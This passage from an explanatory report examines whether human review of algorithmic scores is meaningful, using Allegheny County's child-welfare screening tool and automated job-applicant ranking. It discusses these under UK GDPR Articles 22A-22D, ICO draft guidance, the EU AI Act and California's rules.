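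The trial tested the effect of showing staff a score, not the effect of having them review the software's decisions, because the law would not allow the software to decide alone. The researchers' estimates favour staff with the tool over the tool alone, but under assumptions generous to the software, the difference in harm was too small to distinguish from chance. Access to the score also appeared to remove a large excess of investigations among low-scoring Black children, but the trial included only 170 Black children, so this finding is also uncertain.

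### What families and civil-rights critics object to

Andrew and Lauren Hackney, whose daughter the county took into care, wonder whether the tool singled them out because of their disabilities. Lauren has attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder that affects her memory. A lawyer filed a discrimination complaint for them with the US Justice Department, and filed or helped with claims involving mental health conditions and addiction for two other families, according to ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* The Associated Press (2023) reported in January that the department was scrutinising the tool, and in March that it was investigating possible discrimination. The department does not appear to have published a result.

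The complaint is based on a finding by researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union, reported by Youth Today, that a family's use of county mental health and other behavioural health services could add up to three points to a child's score. Three points can raise a score from 15, which is advisory, to 18, which triggers a default decision. If someone pays a private therapist, the county's data may not include that treatment. WESA (2023), Pittsburgh's public radio station, describes a broader worry that using data collected largely from poor people can automate discrimination against them.

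The county's main reply is that staff can override the tool. The county declined to discuss the Hackneys' case, and in January 2023 it told the Associated Press that it had not heard from the Justice Department. Its 2024 review also argues that the tool has reduced racial disparities, and that concerns parents, lawyers and social workers raised in discussion groups "did not appear justified".

The evidence on race reasonably addresses the concern that the tool would widen racial gaps. The Hackneys' concern remains open because none of the three main studies compares families with and without disabled parents. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff investigated high-scoring families at similar rates in richer and poorer neighbourhoods. This suggests that staff did not override the tool more readily for wealthier families, but poorer families may still be more likely to get a high score.

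The county also stresses that investigators and caseworkers never see the score, so it cannot influence whether they find maltreatment or seek a child's removal. This safeguard is valuable, and a similar one would have helped the Dutch childcare reviewers, but it protects a family only after the investigation has begun. If a family is investigated only because of a high score, the score has still exposed the parents to the visit and to whatever the investigator finds. Cheng and colleagues quote an acknowledgement in the tool's own documentation that investigations have "some potentially deleterious effects on families".

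On its current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the tool as in use and as supporting professional judgement, not replacing it.

### Why staff could disagree

Besides the score, staff had the caller's account, which the model lacked, and the original records, which they could check when the model had processed them incorrectly. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded middling scores but noticed very high and very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said it gave too much weight to the past and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to match it.

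An explanation of the score seems to have mattered less. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed Allegheny screeners who, according to the county's review, did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some reran the tool with slightly different details to try to work this out. They could still disagree with the score because they were comparing it with what they knew about the family. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of the model's inputs could have exposed the fault, but might instead have led staff to trust the list and stop checking the records.

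The order of work probably helped too, because screeners assessed the family before they ran the tool and so had an opinion to defend. They had also learned to screen calls without a score, and the county trained them, was open about the fault and gave researchers access to their decisions. People tend to rely less on automation when they expect to have to justify their choices. Still, some screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work required to disagree with it.

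Nobody has tested these conditions separately, and one of them, screeners' experience of working without the tool, is becoming less common. The study of the faulty scores ends in December 2017, when many screeners could remember doing the job without the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people who started later would be as ready to disagree with the score. After ten years, the office may have few screeners left who have worked without one. The office's 2024 review states that supervisors override the present defaults "regularly" but gives no rate.

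## Hiring: applicants sifted out before a recruiter looks

In recruitment, software often scores applicants first, and a recruiter may never read most of their applications. Allegheny County's call screeners, by contrast, assess every family before they see its score.

Suppose 500 people apply for one job as an office manager. Each answers six written questions. Software scores the answers for "fit" and ranks the applicants. A recruiter spends five minutes reading each of the top 50 applications and chooses one person. The other 499 get the same rejection email.

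### One vacancy, two kinds of rejection

The recruiter genuinely reviews the 50 applications she reads. She knows what those applicants wrote and can choose the one ranked 31st over the one ranked first. The software helped these applicants by putting them in the top 50.

No human decided anything about the other 450 applicants. Somebody chose to stop at 50 because of how much the recruiter had time to read, and she never compared number 51 with number 50. The triage groups here are the read and the unread, and the boundary between them depends on who else applied, so she would have read number 51's application if one higher-ranked person had not applied.

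The recruiter can depart from the ranking only among the 50 applications she reads. If she often hires people from the middle of her list, the employer might argue that she clearly isn't just following the ranking, but even a very high override rate would be no evidence about the other 450.

It is harder to say what the 450 unread applicants lost. Suppose that if the recruiter had read every application, she would have thought 20 people good enough to hire, 14 of them in the top 50 and six further down. At most one of the six would have got the job, so at least 449 of the unread applicants would have been rejected anyway. An average applicant had a one in 500 chance, and losing that for one job hardly seems significant. The loss may be significant for someone who applies to 100 employers that use the same product. If it marks her down each time for the same reason, she may be rejected 100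 times without anyone reading her applications.

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the ICO, the British regulator, offers a practical answer to Binns and Veale's question about actual and possible effects. When similar decisions significantly affect only some people, an organisation should apply the legal safeguards to everyone unless it is confident that it can tell who is significantly affected. An employer that has not read 450 applications cannot know which six came from strong candidates, so all 450 applicants should get the safeguards.

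### British law since February 2026

Britain kept Article 22 of the GDPR when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. The ICO's *Introduction* to its study of recruitment describes this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An employer used to need one of the three exceptions in Article 22, but can now rely on almost any of the ordinary lawful grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests.

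Article 22A keeps the condition about significant effects and defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. Under Article 22C, an employer that automates a significant decision must tell people about it and offer much the same safeguards as before, including human intervention. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, so the test could change without another Act of Parliament.

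The employer can therefore either read the 450 unread applications, which would take 37 and a half hours at five minutes each, or reject them automatically and offer each applicant a human review. If 60 accept, the reviews take five hours. The second route can be lawful, and it gives the employer less reason to pretend that a recruiter considered everyone.

A review after rejection does little for an applicant once the job has been filled, though. If the recruiter has already hired someone when number 112 complains, she can agree that number 112 was excellent but have no job to offer her. The ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, a draft written for the previous law, expected employers to correct errors quickly enough to keep people in the process. In its example, an employer receives 20,000 applications, and software that is 99.9 per cent accurate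 wrongly eliminates 20 suitable people. Those 20 can recognise the error, because the software checks only minimum criteria and they know they meet them. Number 112 can't point to a published standard that she met and the software overlooked, and she could learn only that 111 people ranked above her.

### The regulator's draft, point by point

The ICO reads "decision" broadly, as a conclusion that follows some consideration or analysis and may influence what happens or engage a person's rights. One case in its *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* closely resembles that of the 500 applicants. Software ranks candidates by fit score, managers interview those with the highest scores, and a manager rejects the others by hand without considering every application. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated, even though a person issued them. The manager's later choice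 among the people she has interviewed is a human decision.

The regulator thus looks for a decision at each stage of recruitment, not just when someone is hired. This is the separate-decision reading, at least for stages that eliminate people.

The newer approach treats yes-or-no questions differently. If software rejects everyone who answers that they have no right to work in Britain, a human made the decision in advance by setting the rule. That seems sensible for the right to work, but it is difficult to limit the reasoning to such cases. An employer could ask whether applicants have been out of work for more than six months and reject everyone who answers yes. The older draft listed software that eliminates people whose CVs have gaps because of serious illness among the risks of unfairness. Under the newer approach, a yes-or-no rule with the same result might not count as an automated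 decision, because the software evaluates nothing. Equality law would still apply, but the applicant might have no right to ask for a human review.

For decisions that do involve evaluation, the draft sets several conditions for meaningful human involvement. One is that a human must assess the case before the employer applies the decision and while the outcome can still change. The managers who told the software which traits to look for do not count, because they finished before anyone applied for the job. A clerk who only enters the data does not count either.

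The reviewer also needs discretion and authority to alter the decision. The recruiter has both for the top 50 applicants, and arguably for everyone, if nothing stops her from scrolling down to applicant 300. Having both doesn't help the employer, because under the draft she is also expected to assess each decision and consider the data behind it.

The training condition is demanding because the reviewer should understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. A recruiter who knows that the software marks down short answers can make allowances for someone who writes concisely. But many employers buy their software and may not know how it scores applicants. Knowing the case well probably matters more than a course on the software, for recruiters as for Allegheny's screeners.

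The ICO does not accept occasional spot checks as a substitute, because applicants who are not checked still get a decision without human involvement. If the recruiter reads a random 45 of the 450 remaining applications, she has slightly more than an even chance of missing all six strong candidates. Over 20 such vacancies, she would find about 12 of the 120 strong candidates, enough to show that the software overlooks good people. That would be a reason to change the software, but it would not help the 405 people whose applications she did not read for this vacancy.

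Finally, Article 22A requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision rests on profiling. According to the draft, profiling is often so complex that a reviewer struggles to explain or challenge the result. One recruiter might read all six answers alongside a score, while another sees only the score and a short software-generated summary. Both could spend five minutes on each person before rejecting them, but the second would be examining the profile more than the applicant.

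The British test resembles the decisive-role test in the SCHUFA judgment, except that reliance on the score is only one factor in judging whether the reviewer's involvement was meaningful. A recruiter who studies every application and agrees with the software 97% of the time could therefore be the decision-maker in Britain, though her employer would be wise to record her reasons.

The draft guidance does not appear to be final yet. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and on 13 November the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still referred to "forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products". The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The regulator was still gathering evidence for that code in October, as Rijo reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20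 to submit evidence* (2026). It has had a new legal form since 30 September, when the Information Commission took over the ICO's functions, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). Employers already have to follow the new articles, but a court might interpret them differently from the regulator.

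### If the recruiter sees all 500

An employer might try to solve the problem by showing the recruiter every applicant. Suppose the software now labels 50 applicants green, 150 amber and 300 red, and the recruiter has to click "progress" or "reject" for each one. She spends five minutes on each green application, one minute on each amber one and ten seconds on each red one, which takes seven and a half hours. Spending five minutes on every application would have taken nearly 42 hours.

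In the invented example, the records now show that a human acted on all 500 applications, but ten seconds is only long enough to notice a colour, not to read six answers. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its recruitment study, describes a manager who works in much the same way. She was trained to review every score, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated.

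It is harder to tell whether decisions about the amber applicants are human or automated. A minute might be enough to see that someone has never managed anything, but not to weigh up a mixed application. The recruiter could make human decisions about some of these people and automated ones about others, and the records would not show which were which. The ICO expects employers to involve a human for every candidate at a given stage, not just for those with high scores.

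In its contrasting example, a recruiter goes through all the scores, profiles and answers, consults other material such as CVs, and weighs the software's ranking before making each decision. This is meaningful human involvement, but it gives up much of the time that the software was supposed to save. The ICO's *Key findings* describe a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places. Reading each application for five minutes would take more than 830 hours.

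Even a recruiter who reads everything may see the colour label first, and a red one could make her think less of an answer she would otherwise have liked. The employer could hide the label until she had recorded her own view. That would add very little work and show how often the label then changed her mind.

### What the regulator found when it asked employers

The ICO published *Recruitment rewired* on the same day as the draft guidance. The study draws on evidence that more than 30 employers gave voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO had contacted 37 employers that it thought were likely to be using automated recruitment tools. It held 16 video meetings and 21 discussions by correspondence, read privacy notices and risk assessments, and watched demonstrations of some of the software.

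The ICO concluded that 16 of the employers were probably making solely automated decisions, although most of the employers thought that their software only supported human decisions. Managers could generally see the scores on a dashboard and picked candidates by hand, but the ICO often saw evidence that they were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-ranked applicants. A manager could weigh one applicant's answers while another applicant, at the same stage for the same job, was rejected only for a low score.

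Employers that mistakenly thought they were not automating decisions had not put the required safeguards in place, and their privacy notices did not properly explain how the software worked or what it could mean for candidates. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection, which they could adapt. A few regularly checked their results for bias. All 16 employers agreed to act on the regulator's recommendations.

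Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, a law-firm summary, reports that the regulator wants candidates to know how accurate a tool is but recognises that too much detail could help them game it. The British and Canadian immigration departments gave a similar reason for keeping their criteria secret, but an employer can disclose its software's accuracy without publishing the scoring rules.

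The regulator chose employers it already suspected of using these tools, so 16 out of 37 is not a national rate. It studied how the tools worked, not what happened to applicants, so the study cannot show whether anybody lost a job they would otherwise have got. But it is good evidence that employers can misjudge their own processes, because they described those processes themselves and had good reason to present them well.

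The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a 2024 government survey in which only 1 per cent of British businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10 per cent of the large ones, reported using automated decision-making. The assessment attributes the low rate to many systems keeping a human involved. The recruitment study suggests another explanation, that businesses think a human is involved when nobody really is. That possibility casts doubt on these figures and on another survey in the assessment, in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its output.

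By contrast, 37 per cent of 1,000 British recruitment and human-resources professionals surveyed by Zinc, a background-checking company, said that they automated rejections entirely, according to the ICO. The two surveys covered different people and asked different questions, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, asking about rejections may get a more accurate answer than asking about "automated decision-making", because answers about that legal term depend on how carefully people read it.

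### Why the EU AI Act does not care who decides

The EU's AI Act lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, so employers may use it, but special requirements apply. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task, but it never exempts a system that profiles people. This makes it much less useful for an employer to argue that its ranking only prepares the recruiter's decision.

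Scoring 500 applicants for fit is profiling, because the software evaluates them to predict how they would do the job. The ranking would therefore be high-risk even if the recruiter read all 500 applications and ignored the ranking half the time. Software that only converted CVs to the same layout could probably use the exemption. The Act regulates the sorting whether or not it counts as a decision. Canada's directive on automated decisions similarly covers systems that only assist an official.

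Article 14 of the AI Act requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people should be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. Under Article 26, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of this requires anyone to read each application. A capable supervisor with full power to intervene could watch the rankings for signs of error while 450 applications went unread, and the rejections would still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR.

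Article 86 of the Act may help the rejected applicants more. It applies when an employer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the applicant believes harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The applicant can then demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so the 49 people whose applications the recruiter read and turned down could ask for an explanation, as could the other 450.

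The requirements for high-risk recruitment systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation is in a different part of the Act, but it covers only systems that the postponed rules classify as high-risk, so it presumably won't apply until then either.

### California's narrower test

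Whether California's rules apply depends much more on the human's role, because they cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making in certain important decisions, including hiring. The state's privacy regulator finalised the rules in July 2025, its Office of Administrative Law approved them that September, and the duties on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027 (Rijo, *Explaining automated decision-making*, 2026).

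The rules define "substantially" narrowly, as using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. A human counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

For the office job, this would probably give the same results as British law. It would cover the 450 unread applicants but not the 50 whom the recruiter considered. It would probably also cover the applicants marked red, since nobody can analyse an application in ten seconds.

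Californian and EU law differ when the recruiter reads everything carefully but nearly always follows the score. An earlier draft of the Californian rules would have covered technology that was a key factor in a human's decision, which is close to the decisive-role test, but the regulator removed that part. An employer in California can therefore rely heavily on a score as long as its recruiter does the required analysis, while under the AI Act the same software would be high-risk however the recruiter used it.

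Employers covered by California's rules must notify people in advance, tell them on request how the technology was used in their case, and usually let them opt out. They need not offer an opt-out in hiring if they use the software only to assess whether someone can do the job, and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An applicant might then be told that software will rank her but be able to avoid it only by not applying.

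### Would a careful recruiter correct a biased ranking?

British and Californian law both treat a properly equipped reviewer as a reason to lift the special rules. That makes most sense if such reviewers notice and correct bad advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service.

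Their experiment involved 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a "generic" AI system that discriminated or one designed to be fair. The researchers also looked at how participants chose without AI, and afterwards held interviews and workshops with participants and experts on fair AI.

The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair system and the generic system, which discriminated. Suppose, for illustration, that they accept 70 per cent of recommendations from either system, and that 20 of every 100 recommendations from the generic system wrongly favour a man. If they treat those 20 like the rest, they will accept 14 and reject six. The six rejections help some women, but only because the professionals reject 30 per cent of all recommendations, including good ones. Gaudeul and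 colleagues concluded that human oversight did not prevent the generic system's discrimination.

Bias of this kind is hard to spot from a single case. If software recommends a man over a similarly qualified woman, there may be a good reason, and a reviewer would have to compare hundreds of recommendations to see that women lose most of the close contests. A reviewer who is told she can disagree with the software still lacks that comparison. An employer can make it from its own records, so the few employers in the British study that regularly checked their results for bias may have done more for applicants than those that only had a manager review the results on a dashboard.

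The fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but not nationality bias. The participants' choices reflected their own preferences as closely with AI as without it, so they had not simply handed the decision to the software. But some of those preferences may have been prejudices. This could explain why fair advice did not reduce the nationality bias, although the result does not prove it.

Allegheny County's staff look better by comparison, but they were doing their real jobs and knew things about each family that the tool did not, conditions an experiment can't fully reproduce. Kaya and Bogers (2026) also note that few researchers have directly compared the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted hiring decisions.

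The professionals in the experiment could reject the recommendation they were shown, but the recruiter who sees only the top 50 cannot reconsider anyone ranked lower. Suppose half of the 500 applicants are women, as qualified on average as the men, but the software favours men and fills the top 50 with 40 men and ten women. Even if the recruiter treats all 50 fairly, she will hire a man about four times out of five.
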